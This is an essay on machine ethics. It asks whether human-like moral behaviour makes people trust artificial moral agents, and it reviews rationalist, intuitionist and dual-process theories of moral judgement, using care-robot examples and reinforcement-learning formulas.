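# Human-like moral behaviour and trust in machines: rationalist, intuitionist and combined models in the design of artificial moral agents

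## What does it mean for a machine to act morally and for people to trust it?

Machine ethics, which some researchers call artificial morality, is the study of whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account when they act. Machines can need to do this even in ordinary work. Suppose a robot in a care home brings a resident her evening medicine and she refuses it. The robot can accept her refusal, ask again in an hour, try to persuade her, or alert a nurse or her family. Concern for her health is a reason to press her, respect for her independence is a reason to leave her alone, and calling her family would take away some of her privacy. The robot's software determines which option it takes, without a person deciding at that moment.

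Some designers hold that people will accept artificial moral agents only if they behave morally in the way humans do. Experiments can support or undermine this claim about human psychology. The claim also depends on how humans behave morally, which psychologists disagree about. In the rationalist model, people reach moral judgements by conscious reasoning, while in the intuitionist model they reach them by quick, automatic evaluation and usually find their reasons afterwards. In combined models, both processes contribute to moral judgement.

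### Artificial moral agents

An artificial moral agent is a machine that takes morally relevant facts into account when choosing what to do. The care robot qualifies if the resident's refusal, or the danger of a missed dose, affects its choice. A system that only recommends what the nurse ought to do, and leaves the action to her, is an artificial moral advisor.

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of agent. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects on people, like a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its fixed reactions; Moor's examples include the cockpit alarm that warns pilots of approaching ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in varied situations and find a reasonable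 resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do the same, and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something, as beliefs are). The standard example is a normal adult human. A pill dispenser that locks after one dose is an implicit ethical agent, while a robot that weighs a patient's refusal of medication against the medical risk is an explicit one. Moor thought research should focus on explicit agents, which he considered both worthwhile and feasible.

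The distinction between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allowed that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles. A trained neural network can therefore count as explicit, even if nobody can identify its principles. Psychologists also use the terms more loosely. For Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, an implicit moral machine is any machine whose actions can have morally significant consequences. This includes a diagnostic program whose errors can harm patients, whether or not anyone built ethics into it.

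Moral judgement also differs from moral action. A judgement is an evaluation, such as that forcing the medicine on the resident would be wrong, or that a nurse who forgot it deserves blame. An action is what the agent then does. People often judge well but act badly, out of temptation or fear. Similarly, a machine can reach a sound verdict with no means of carrying it out, or behave acceptably by reflex without evaluating anything. In *Integrating robot ethics and machine morality*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2015) treats the two as separate abilities and notes that recent psychological research has concentrated on judgement.

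A machine has to notice that a situation calls for a moral response before it can give one. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) gives the example of a passenger on a full bus when an elderly woman gets on. Deciding to offer her the seat is easy, but looking up and seeing that the situation calls for it is harder. Similarly, a care robot has to recognise that a turned head is a refusal before it can respond to it.

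### Trust and trustworthiness

To trust someone is to accept being vulnerable to them. Malle explains in *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?* that the other party's future action could bring some benefit but also carries a risk, which the person who trusts accepts because they expect the other party to keep it small. A resident who lets a robot manage her medicine risks getting a wrong dose, being nagged, and having the robot tell her daughter things she would rather keep private.

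Philosophers usually separate trust from mere reliance. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions*, uses an example from Katherine Hawley. If a friend promises to look after a precious vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology, but if a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner is only disappointed. The prevailing philosophical view, as Donati describes it, is that machines are like the shelf, so people can rely on them but are mistaken to talk of trusting them. Donati thinks this view leaves out something moral in people's dealings with machines that can do them serious good or harm.

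Psychologists can study whether people take a trusting attitude towards machines without settling that dispute, since people can do so whether or not the attitude is appropriate. But Malle reports that about 20% of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and that they decline more often when the robot is simpler.

The word "moral" matters there because people can have two different kinds of confidence in an agent. Ullman and Malle's (2019) questionnaire *MDMT*, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, distinguishes capacity trust, which is confidence that an agent is able and reliable, from moral trust, which is confidence that it is sincere, fair and well disposed. The HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of scales for research on human-robot interaction, lists the questionnaire's sixteen items in *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* (2024). The capacity items include "predictable",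 "consistent", "skilled" and "meticulous", and the moral items include "candid", "genuine", "principled" and "has integrity". The resident may be quite sure that the robot never mixes up her pills and still doubt that it is candid with her about what it passes on.

In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (2019), the same two psychologists tested with 798 participants whether trust needed finer divisions. The answers best fitted the two broad kinds, capacity trust and moral trust. Malle's more recent version of the questionnaire keeps both kinds, but calls capacity trust "performance trust" and adds benevolence to moral trust.

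Trustworthiness is a property of the party being trusted. Donati quotes the philosopher Karen Jones's definition: a trustworthy person is competent in the matter at hand and would treat the fact that someone is counting on her as a compelling reason to act as counted on. People may trust a charming robot with a faulty dispenser more than it deserves, and a blunt, accurate one less. Questionnaires measure only people's attitudes, so Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, describe theirs as a measure of perceived trustworthiness. A design that raises the score has made people more trusting, but has not necessarily made the machine safer to trust.

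### Minds and dilemmas

What people expect of a machine depends partly on the kind of mind they think it has. *Artificial Morality* (Kušić and Nurkić, 2019) summarises research on mind perception by Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz, who found that people perceive minds along two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel). People hold an entity responsible to the extent that they see agency in it, and grant it rights to the extent that they see experience. They also tend to see a given individual fairly consistently as either a moral agent, who does good or harm, or a moral patient, who receives it, which is known as moral typecasting. Kušić and Nurkić infer that because people encounter machines as agents, they will blame machines for what they do without thinking them entitled to protection.

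Malle found that people credit robots with little or no experience but a moderate degree of moral and social cognition, which fits the first half of this picture reasonably well. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that agency and experience are continuous dimensions, so people need not sort machines into one category or the other.

Experimenters often use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several, to find out which moral considerations matter to people. The best known are versions of the trolley problem, which goes back to the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the switch version, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever that diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the bystander stands on a bridge above the track next to a heavy man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path.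 The utilitarian answer is to pull the lever and push the man, because the outcome is better. The deontological answer is to do neither, because such harm is wrong even when it would save more lives. These labels describe only the answers, so someone who would pull the lever need not be a utilitarian about anything else.

Berberich and Diepold consider trolley cases poor guides to moral life because they are highly improbable, give no feedback on what one does, and come already labelled as moral problems, so nobody has to recognise them as such. They appeal to experimenters because they hold the outcomes fixed and leave little but the moral choice to vary. Some of Malle's examples are closer to practice. In one, a cancer patient begs a robot nurse for more morphine when the supervising doctor cannot be reached. In another, a rescue robot hears two faint voices under earthquake rubble, a child's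 and an older adult's, and must choose which to follow.

### Four ways to be human-like

The claim that a machine "behaves morally in the way humans do" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

A machine can be human-like in four ways. The first is in its verdicts. A care robot meets this standard if it decides as people would, perhaps by letting someone refuse a vitamin tablet but calling a nurse if they refuse a heart drug. The second is in the process that leads to the verdict. A robot might apply explicit rules about consent and risk, which resembles the rationalist picture of human judgement, or respond quickly on the basis of many past examples, which is closer to the intuitionist picture. It might also run a computation that has no human counterpart. The third is in how it expresses its decision, including its wording and tone, a pause before answering,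 a show of sympathy and the reasons it offers. The fourth is in the appearance of its face and body.

A designer can change any of these without changing the others. Malle suggests, for example, that a robot without feelings could be competent to make moral judgements, since there is little evidence that these require emotion. Such a robot would reach the same verdicts as people by a different process. Malle also thinks that a robot could respond to pain in sympathetic language without feeling anything, combining a human manner with a non-human process.

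When a robot gives its reasons, the explanation is part of its manner, even though it describes its process. Malle wants robots to explain themselves in terms that people can follow, such as beliefs and desires, whatever formalism they compute in. This is sensible advice, but it means that a robot can sound as if it had deliberated like a person when it did not.

"Human-like verdict" is ambiguous, because the choice people would approve in a human may differ from the one they want from a machine. Malle raises this question about dilemmas and reports an early comparison in which people held a human and a robot to slightly different standards.

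### The hypothesis and its sources

The hypothesis is that people will place more trust, especially moral trust, in a machine's decisions as the machine becomes more human-like in one or more of the four respects. Its supporters have not all meant the same respect.

Malle was impatient with the question of whether a robot could "really" be a moral agent, and thought it more useful to ask to what degree a robot might have each of the abilities that people expect of one another. Malle listed five such abilities. An earlier list, in *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz, 2014), had four because it combined norms and the language for them.

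The first two of the five are a moral vocabulary and a system of norms. An agent needs words for norms ("fair"), for violations ("reckless") and for responses to violations ("forgiveness"). Malle cites a study in which 300 people rated 28 verbs of moral criticism. The verbs differed mainly in intensity and in whether the critic addressed the offender, so a robot could begin with a few typical verbs of each sort. Norms are harder to provide because they are very numerous, depend on context and conflict with one another. Malle concluded that programmers could not write them all down in advance, and that a robot would have to learn many of them much as a child does, from examples and correction.

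The next component, moral cognition and affect, covers detecting norm violations and working out who is to blame. People typically judge first whether a violation was intentional. If so, they look for the agent's reasons; if not, they ask whether the agent could and should have prevented it. The remaining two components are moral decision making and action, and moral communication, which includes criticising others, justifying one's own conduct and refusing improper orders. In the care home, a robot with all five would know what "refuse" and "consent" imply, have learned when staff may press a resident, recognise a breach, act accordingly, and be able to tell the resident why it called the nurse.

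Malle linked moral behaviour to trust mainly through empathy, arguing that people trust someone who responds with feeling to another's plight far more than someone who assesses it coldly, even if the cold assessment is correct. Malle added that a robot might earn similar trust by perceiving distress and responding in sympathetic language. Malle cited no experiment for either claim. The article does report a comparison of a human and a robot in the same dilemma, but participants judged permissibility, wrongness and blame, not trust.

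Malle also did not recommend copying people in every respect. A robot without selfish desires would not need to resist temptation. It could criticise without anger, and refuse a bad order without fear of losing its friends. In this account, human competence is a guide to what people will look for in a robot. *Robot Morality* (2017) raises three objections to the account: its argument from function is too simple, its components are inconsistent, and it relies on the ordinary idea of a person, which brings back the question of what machines are.

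Kušić and Nurkić built on Malle's framework and mainly emphasised emotion. They argue that people see machines as agents that cannot feel. Emotions such as compassion and guilt move humans to help others, so people expect an agent without emotions to be reluctant to help. They perceive it as cold and distrust it, and society is slower to accept it. Kušić and Nurkić propose making machines more like humans, in the long run by giving them something like emotion. Until then, they propose making machines' decisions transparent, with explanations that people find psychologically compelling. They also mention that flawless performance strikes people as artificial, and that some designers have deliberately built machines that make mistakes when they dance or draw.

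Their main experimental evidence comes from bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses; a refusal leaves both with nothing. Human players usually offer close to an equal split, and usually reject proposals that give the proposer more than about 70%. In the dictator game, the second player cannot refuse. Shoji Nagataki and colleagues (2019) had people play with humans and with robots. Participants offered both humans and robots nearly half in both games, and they rejected unfair offers from either.

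Kušić and Nurkić took this as a hopeful sign for the social standing of machines, but warned that the literature was still too limited for firm conclusions. The result does suggest that people apply norms of fairness to robots. However, the reported comparison is between human and robot players, not between warm and cold robots or open and opaque ones, so the claim that coldness leads to distrust still rests on argument.

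Berberich and Diepold agreed that acceptance is central and that machines should eventually behave as good people do. They proposed that a machine is moral for all practical purposes if people dealing with it cannot tell its moral behaviour from a human's. But they warned that machines approaching this standard could unsettle people. The roboticist Masahiro Mori had suggested in 1970 that people feel an unconscious aversion to machines that look almost, but not quite, human, a dip in acceptance known as the uncanny valley. Berberich and Diepold argued that the valley extends to behaviour. They attributed the eeriness to inconsistency, which arises when a machine leads people to expect a human and then falls short. On their account, an industrial arm or a robot vacuum cleaner does not unsettle people, because it looks and acts like a machine throughout.

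They expected that as autonomous machines moved from factories into homes, the machines' actions would come to resemble human actions. Without moral consideration behind them, however, the actions would never be quite alike, and people would reject the machines. Moral behaviour was, in their view, the last gap, and they proposed to close it with machines that learn virtues from experience and good examples. Such machines would not always be friendly. A care robot should be gentle, but a robot tutor should sometimes scold, partly because people would not otherwise accept it.

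This prediction differs sharply from that of Kušić and Nurkić, who treat added human-likeness as something that helps people accept a machine. If Berberich and Diepold are right, a care robot that has a sympathetic voice but slightly misjudges when to drop a subject could put residents off more than a plain dispenser would. They did not test this prediction experimentally. They relied on Mori's idea and on a 2016 study by Karl MacDorman and Debaleena Chattopadhyay, which linked the eerie feeling to inconsistent realism and did not deal with moral conduct.

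## Do people reach moral judgements by reasoning, by intuition or by both?

A designer who wants a machine to make moral judgements as people do needs to know how people make them. Suppose a nurse learns that a colleague has been hiding pills in the jam of a resident who refuses to take them, and the nurse thinks this is wrong. On the rationalist model, she reached this judgement by reasoning about consent, deception and the medical risk. On the intuitionist model, she judged it wrong by intuition and thought of consent only when somebody asked her to explain. Combined models include both reasoning and intuition, but differ over when each operates and what it contributes.

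Philosophers also use "rationalism" and "intuitionism" to name theories of moral knowledge. Rationalism is the view that reason alone can grasp moral truths, and intuitionism is the view that people can see some moral truths directly, without argument. The psychological models describe only how people arrive at their judgements, so someone can accept the intuitionist model and still think that a judgement needs good arguments to justify it.

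### Kohlberg and the rationalist model

The rationalist model dominated moral psychology for decades, largely through the work of Lawrence Kohlberg. Building on Jean Piaget's studies of children, Kohlberg presented children and adults with moral dilemmas and asked what the person in the story should do and why. In the best known, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that may save his dying wife.

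Kohlberg scored people's reasons rather than their verdicts, so two people who disagreed about Heinz could be at the same stage. He grouped six stages into three levels. At the lowest level, children judge an act by what it brings the person who does it. They might say that Heinz should not steal because he will go to prison, or that he should because he needs his wife. At the conventional level, people appeal to what others would approve of, and later to law and social order. At the postconventional level, which many adults never reach, they appeal to rights that laws ought to protect, and finally to principles they think valid for everyone. Kohlberg thought children moved up as they learned to see a situation from other people's points of view.

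The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, quotes Kohlberg's claim that "the moral force in personality is cognitive". Kohlberg accepted that feelings such as sympathy enter into a decision, but he thought reasoning determines how they affect it. He meant conscious reasoning, which people carry out in ordinary moral language.

The interviews are good evidence that people can reason about moral problems and that their reasons become more sophisticated as they grow up. They are much weaker evidence that these reasons produce the judgements, because people may come up with reasons only when the interviewer asks. Haidt makes this point about a 1991 study by Elliot Turiel and colleagues, in which people who thought that life begins at conception generally opposed abortion. Turiel's group took the belief to explain the judgement, but people who already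 felt that abortion was wrong might have adopted the belief to support that feeling, which would produce the same correlation.

Children's answers raise a similar doubt. A child at Kohlberg's first stage may say that an act is wrong because the culprit will get punished. Yet young children also say that hitting and hair-pulling are wrong even if they go unpunished, and even if an adult tells someone to do them. The child is probably repeating a reason she has heard from adults rather than giving the rule she judges by.

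Haidt also suspected that the interviews made people reason more than usual. When a stranger asks whether Heinz should still steal if he did not love his wife, people have to deliberate in a way they do not when gossiping about a neighbour. If so, the interviews are a poor sample of everyday judgement. They still show that people reason when they have to, as they do on a hospital ethics committee.

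Kohlberg's scores also predict behaviour poorly. Augusto Blasi reviewed the research in 1980 and found that people who reasoned at higher stages tended to behave somewhat better, but intelligence may explain much of the connection. Two later studies compared people who had done an exceptional amount for others with people who had not, and found no difference in their moral reasoning.

### Haidt's social intuitionist model

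Haidt reversed Kohlberg's order, proposing that a quick intuition usually causes the judgement and that reasoning follows if someone needs it. He defined moral reasoning as conscious mental activity that transforms information about people to reach a moral judgement. It takes effort, and the reasoner can control it and is aware of at least some of its steps. In a moral intuition, by contrast, a judgement appears in consciousness suddenly, with a feeling of liking or dislike and without any awareness of having weighed evidence. Haidt counted both as forms of cognition, so he was not contrasting thought with emotion.

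The model has six links, four of them common and two rare. In the intuitive judgement link, a person perceives an event and reaches a verdict. The nurse hears about the jam and immediately feels that it is wrong. In the post hoc reasoning link, she looks for arguments for the verdict she already has. When her manager asks why she objects, she mentions the lack of consent, or the danger that the resident will leave half the jam and get half the dose.

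The other two common links connect one person to another. In reasoned persuasion, the nurse puts her arguments to her colleague. Haidt thought that such arguments rarely succeed by logic, and that when they do succeed, it is because they trigger a new intuition in the listener. Asking the colleague to imagine someone doing this to her own mother may therefore achieve more than explaining the law on consent. Social persuasion needs no argument. If the colleague learns that everyone else on the ward disapproves, that alone may change how she feels about the trick with the jam, and not only what she is willing to say about it.

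In Haidt's model, reasoning does affect judgement, but mostly other people's. A moral discussion is a cycle in which each person has an intuition, finds reasons for it and offers them to the other, whose intuitions may then shift. If one of them starts without a strong intuition, their views are likely to converge somewhat. If both start with strong, opposing intuitions, as in a quarrel over abortion, they may end up further apart, because each responds to the other's attacks by looking for a better defence. Haidt's example of successful persuasion is Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech, which used metaphors and images more than logic to get white Americans to feel that segregation was unjust.

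A person can change her own mind through the two rare links, reasoned judgement and private reflection. In reasoned judgement, she overrides an intuition by force of logic. Haidt expected this mainly when the intuition is weak and she has mental capacity to spare, and he thought a strong intuition would often persist beneath the new opinion. In private reflection, she thinks about the case until a competing intuition arises, typically by putting herself in someone else's place. The nurse might picture the stroke that the resident risks without her pills. She would then feel both intuitions, and could follow the stronger one or apply a principle to choose between them. Haidt complained that rationalists had concentrated on these two links and neglected the other four.

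Some of the evidence for the model is experimental. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust when they read a particular word ("take" for some, "often" for others). The participants then read six mildly disgusting stories and judged the conduct in them. They condemned it more harshly when the story contained their word, even though the disgust the word triggered had nothing to do with the conduct.

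Haidt relied on research outside morality as evidence of post hoc reasoning. In an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter, some people took a placebo pill that they believed would cause the same symptoms as electric shock. They then tolerated four times as much shock as people who had not taken the pill, apparently because they blamed the pill for their racing hearts. Only a quarter of them said that this had crossed their minds. The others gave different explanations. One said he had got used to shocks when he built radios as a boy.

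Haidt presented the model as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, because so much of the evidence came from outside moral psychology. He also did not recommend trusting intuitions, and noted that following them in public policy and public health can have disastrous results. The model leaves fairly open which features of a situation an intuition responds to, a gap that later proposals such as the agent-deed-consequence model are meant to fill.

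### Do people judge without having reasons?

The most famous evidence for the intuitionist model comes from interviews with about thirty students at the University of Virginia, which Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy described in an unpublished 2000 paper. In one story used in the interviews, a brother and sister called Julie and Mark sleep together once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, decide not to do it again and keep it a secret, which makes them feel closer. The interviewer asked whether this was OK, then played devil's advocate by pointing out that the story ruled out the harms the student mentioned.

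At the start, 20% of the students said the siblings' behaviour was OK, and by the end 32% did. About two-thirds still condemned it after the interviewer had challenged their reasons, and many said they could not explain why but just knew it was wrong. The researchers called this moral dumbfounding, which means holding to a moral judgement without being able to give a reason for it. In an interview with Sommers (2005), Haidt recalled that some students were flustered while others were "comfortably dumbfounded".

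A follow-up experiment quoted in the lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding* supports Haidt's reading. When researchers gave participants a second task that occupied their conscious attention, more participants became dumbfounded, but their judgements stayed the same. If conscious reasoning had produced the judgements, interfering with it should have changed at least some of them.

Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, argued that the students did have reasons and that the interview discouraged them from saying so. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. On average, these students gave 83 to the idea that the siblings would keep their secret, but only 25 to the idea that the relationship would not suffer and 20 to the idea that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them.

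The same researchers then interviewed 28 other students, and 21 condemned the siblings. None of the 19 who heard the counterargument changed their verdict. Fifteen of the 21 agreed that they had no strong reason but just felt it was wrong, so they looked dumbfounded. But when the interviewer asked whether they could believe that the act would have no bad consequences, all 21 said no. Most of those confronted with this inconsistency said they had felt pressed to answer as if there were no harm.

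In a third study, Royzman and colleagues searched a sample of 53 students for any who really had no reason for condemning the siblings. To qualify, a student had to accept that the siblings' act was harmless and believe that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen students met both conditions, but ten of them had not condemned the siblings. The researchers interviewed the other four. One had meant only that society disapproves, one withdrew her verdict and one gave up the principle. The fourth, just under 2% of the sample, stood by both the verdict and the principle.

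Cillian McHugh and several collaborators have since defended a weaker version of the finding. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), they repeated the interviews and developed a computer task in which 20% of one sample and 16% of another admitted to having no reason. In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, they replied to Royzman that someone who endorses a reason on a questionnaire has not necessarily based a judgement on it. They asked whether people also mentioned the reason unprompted and applied it consistently to other cases. Few did, and some of the rest were still dumbfounded.

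Moral dumbfounding also occurs among people other than Western students and over acts other than incest. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, gave people four stories, each with counterarguments, and counted them as dumbfounded if they chose the answer saying that they thought the act was wrong but could not think of a reason. About half of 42 Chinese students and half of 181 Indian participants did so at least once. Among the Indian participants, 26% were dumbfounded by the footbridge version of the trolley problem and 18% by the incest story. For every story in every sample, however, more people said that they could give a reason than admitted to having none.

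Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than the original interviews suggested. It is also weaker evidence against reasoning than Haidt supposed, because a person who cannot give a reason now may have had one when she formed the view. David Pizarro and Paul Bloom objected in 2003 that Haidt's model underrates reasoning in a similar way, because people's earlier reasoning shapes their later intuitions. Someone who thinks hard about animal suffering and gives up meat may, a few years later, feel disgust at a steak without going through the argument again. McHugh and colleagues accept that this can happen, since in their account a person who repeatedly applies a rule to different cases comes to apply it automatically.

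The students believed that incest would harm the siblings, but Royzman and colleagues acknowledge that the students may have inferred the harm from their sense that incest was wrong. Haidt found the same problem in Turiel's study of abortion. Asking people for their reasons does not show whether the reasons came before the judgement, so other researchers have tried to observe or interfere with the processes of judgement more directly.

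### Greene's dual-process theory

In *Our multi-system moral psychology*, Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) argued for a consensus that several psychological systems contribute to moral judgement. The best-known theory of this kind is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. It holds that, in sacrificial dilemmas, an automatic emotional response to harming someone produces the deontological answer, and controlled reasoning about harms and benefits produces the utilitarian one. Most people would pull the lever in the switch case, but only a minority would push the man off the footbridge. Greene's explanation is that people reason in both cases that five deaths are worse than one, but only the thought of pushing someone triggers a strong emotional response.

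The theory grew out of a brain-imaging study that Greene and colleagues published in 2001. They scanned two groups of nine people as each person answered sixty dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", like the footbridge case, some were "impersonal", like the switch case, and some had nothing to do with morality. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that earlier research had associated with emotion, and less in areas associated with working memory. In 2004 the group reported more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which supports controlled thought, when people gave utilitarian answers.

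Brain scans show only that certain activity accompanies an answer, and most brain areas do more than one job. Studies of patients with brain damage provide better evidence of causes. People with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps feelings influence decisions, give fewer deontological answers than other people, but only in personal dilemmas. Apparently, losing an emotional response makes them more willing to approve of pushing the man.

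Greene also tested the theory with cognitive load, a second task that uses up attention. If utilitarian answers depend on effortful reasoning, load should make them slower or rarer. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) summarises Greene's 2008 experiment, in which 82 people searched for digits while they considered dilemmas. The task slowed their utilitarian answers by 0.75 seconds but did not slow their deontological answers. However, they gave as many utilitarian answers with the task as without it, although the theory had led Greene to expect fewer.

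Later experiments produced conflicting results. Several small ones found fewer utilitarian answers under cognitive load or time pressure. Tinghög and colleagues then ran a much larger test, with more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States, and found that neither affected people's answers. This result counts against Greene's prediction but does not settle whether people judge by reasoning alone or by intuition alone, since both theories predict no difference. In 2025, *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* even reported more utilitarian answers under high load, in dilemmas that called for action.

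Bence Bago and Wim De Neys reported a more direct test in *The intuitive greater good* (2019). Participants answered the same dilemma twice, first under time pressure and cognitive load, which left little room for deliberation, and then with as much time as they liked. If Greene was right, people who ended up with the utilitarian answer should mostly have begun with the deontological one and corrected it. In four studies, more than 70% of the final utilitarian answers came from people who had also given that answer first.

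Bago and De Neys concluded that people have utilitarian intuitions as well as deontological ones, and that the judgement depends on how strong each is. On this view a person can feel at the same time that she must save the five and that she must not push the man. Tinghög and colleagues describe a similar proposal by Burcu Gürçay and Jonathan Baron, in which both answers are available from the start and the outcome depends on the person and the dilemma.

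Deliberation does not reliably favour the utilitarian answer. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments, with 165, 249 and 503 participants, in which researchers asked people either to think about reasons or to rely on intuition. Those who thought about reasons gave more weight to moral norms but not to consequences. *Bright mind, moral mind?* describes three further studies in which more intelligent people were no more likely to give utilitarian answers.

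The ordinary dilemmas may also mix up different motives. Someone who refuses to push the man may be respecting a norm against killing, or may be reluctant to do anything at all. Bertram Gawronski and colleagues used dilemmas that separate these motives, and found that cognitive load made people more reluctant to act without making them less sensitive to consequences. The lecture notes *Conflicting Evidence against a Dual-Process Theory of Moral Judgement* point out that these results are hard to reconcile with those of Bago and De Neys, even though both sets of results undermine Greene's theory.

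The dispute matters beyond psychology because Greene used the theory to argue that utilitarian judgements are more reliable than deontological ones. *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy* (De Neys, 2020) criticised the assumption that deliberate thinking, which psychologists call System 2, is correct by definition. If people can reach either kind of judgement by intuition or deliberation, the fact that someone deliberated does not show that her judgement is right.

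Greene has since given up part of the theory, accepting in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that De Neys had made a compelling case that these dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. But Greene still thought that strong evidence, mainly from patients with brain damage, supported two distinct processes, one emotional and one rational. Researchers still disagree about what the two processes are if speed does not separate them.

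### Values of actions and values of outcomes

In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman proposed a different division between the two processes behind moral judgement, in which one attaches value to actions and the other to outcomes. He thought the contrast between emotion and reason could not be right, because each process needs both. A person who reasons that five deaths are worse than one must also care about the deaths, or she would have no motive to act. And a person who recoils from pushing the man but not from pulling the lever must have registered how each act causes harm.

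The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards and punishments. A model-free learner stores a value for each action in each situation, and adjusts it after experience. The standard formula is:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in situation s, and r is the reward or punishment that follows. max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action available in the next situation, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that future value counts. The part in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the learner got and what it expected. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the error changes the stored value. Because the next action's value counts as if it were a reward, value gradually spreads back from a good or bad result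 to the steps that led to it. The learner comes to favour or avoid those steps without storing any record of what they lead to.

A model-based planner has a model of the world, and uses it to work out what each action would bring about. For a single choice, the value of an action is:

V(s, a) = the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of P(o | s, a) × U(o)

P(o | s, a) is the probability of outcome o if the planner takes action a in situation s, and U(o) is how good or bad that outcome is. Planning this way is close to what people usually call reasoning about consequences. It is flexible, since a new fact immediately changes the result, but it requires far more computation when there are many options and steps.

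Suppose that each death in the footbridge case has a value of −1. If pushing the man is certain to stop the trolley, the planner gives pushing a value of −1 and standing still a value of −5, so it favours pushing. If there is a 10% chance that the trolley will kill both the man and the five, the value of pushing becomes 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−6) = −1.5, and the planner still favours pushing.

The model-free value of an action depends on what followed it in the past. For example, a child might push other children on three occasions, each ending in tears and a scolding with a value of −4. If the stored value of pushing starts at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and anything after the scolding is ignored, the stored value after the first push is 0 + 0.5 × (−4 − 0) = −2. After the second it is −2 + 0.5 × (−4 + 2) = −3, and after the third it is −3.5. Years later on the footbridge, pushing still has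 a value of −3.5, while standing still, which has no particular history, has a value of 0. The model-free system therefore favours standing still. Both values would be the same even if there were five hundred people on the track.

The switch case produces no such conflict. Pulling levers has rarely led to trouble, so its stored value is close to 0, the same as for doing nothing. The planner's values of −1 and −5 therefore determine the choice, and most people do pull the lever.

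When the planner and the stored values disagree, as they do on the footbridge, researchers on reinforcement learning often take a weighted average of the two values. If both count equally, pushing gets 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−3.5) = −2.25 and standing still gets 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.5, so pushing scores slightly higher. If the planner's weight falls to 0.4, pushing gets −2.5 and standing still gets −2, so standing still scores higher. The two options score the same at a planner weight of about 0.47. The scale is arbitrary, but the example shows how two people with the same values and the same history could disagree about the footbridge because they give the planner different weights.

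Cushman had some direct evidence that people attach value to actions themselves. In one experiment, people pretended to cause harm, for example by firing a fake gun at the experimenter or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, although they knew nobody would get hurt. The reaction was weaker when they watched someone else do the same, so merely thinking of a harmful outcome cannot explain it. In another set of studies, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject utilitarian harm in dilemmas, even when they answered the two questions two years apart. Their expected distress at seeing a footballer break a leg predicted their answers weakly or not at all.

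The proposal also accounts for some distinctions people draw in dilemmas. They usually think killing with poison is worse than withholding an antidote. A model-free system mainly stores values for actions, so it attaches little negative value to an omission. People also think using someone's death as a means is worse than causing it as a side effect. Cushman suggested that adopting a goal can work like an action, so that the goal "harm this person" acquires a negative value of its own. In the footbridge case, the plan works only if the trolley hits the man, whereas diverting the trolley would work even if nobody were on the side track.

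Cushman could explain dumbfounding in the same terms. On this account, people condemn Julie and Mark because the action itself has a negative value for them, but when they have to justify the verdict they look for bad outcomes, and the story rules out the obvious ones. Cushman did not think learning explained the aversion to incest, which seems to rest at least partly on an evolved mechanism for recognising close relatives. Controlled thought can also evaluate actions, as when a person consciously applies a rule against lying, so the distinction between actions and outcomes does not exactly match the one between automatic and controlled thinking.

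### What a human-like machine would do

Suppose a doctor tells a care robot to hide a resident's pills in her jam. If the rationalist model is correct, a robot that decides as people do would identify the relevant principles, such as honesty, consent and the duty to prevent harm, and work out which takes priority. If it refused, it could cite the principles that led to its decision.

If Haidt is right, a human-like robot would refuse at once, because the request resembles others that it has learned to treat as wrong. It would look for reasons only when the doctor asked for them, and those reasons might not be what caused the refusal. A vivid comparison or the staff's disapproval could also change its response the next time. Haidt thought that any machine that can follow rules could reason, but that intuition depends on the brain and body in which it takes place. Human intuition would therefore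 be harder to reproduce in a machine than human reasoning, even if the machine could reach the same verdicts as people.

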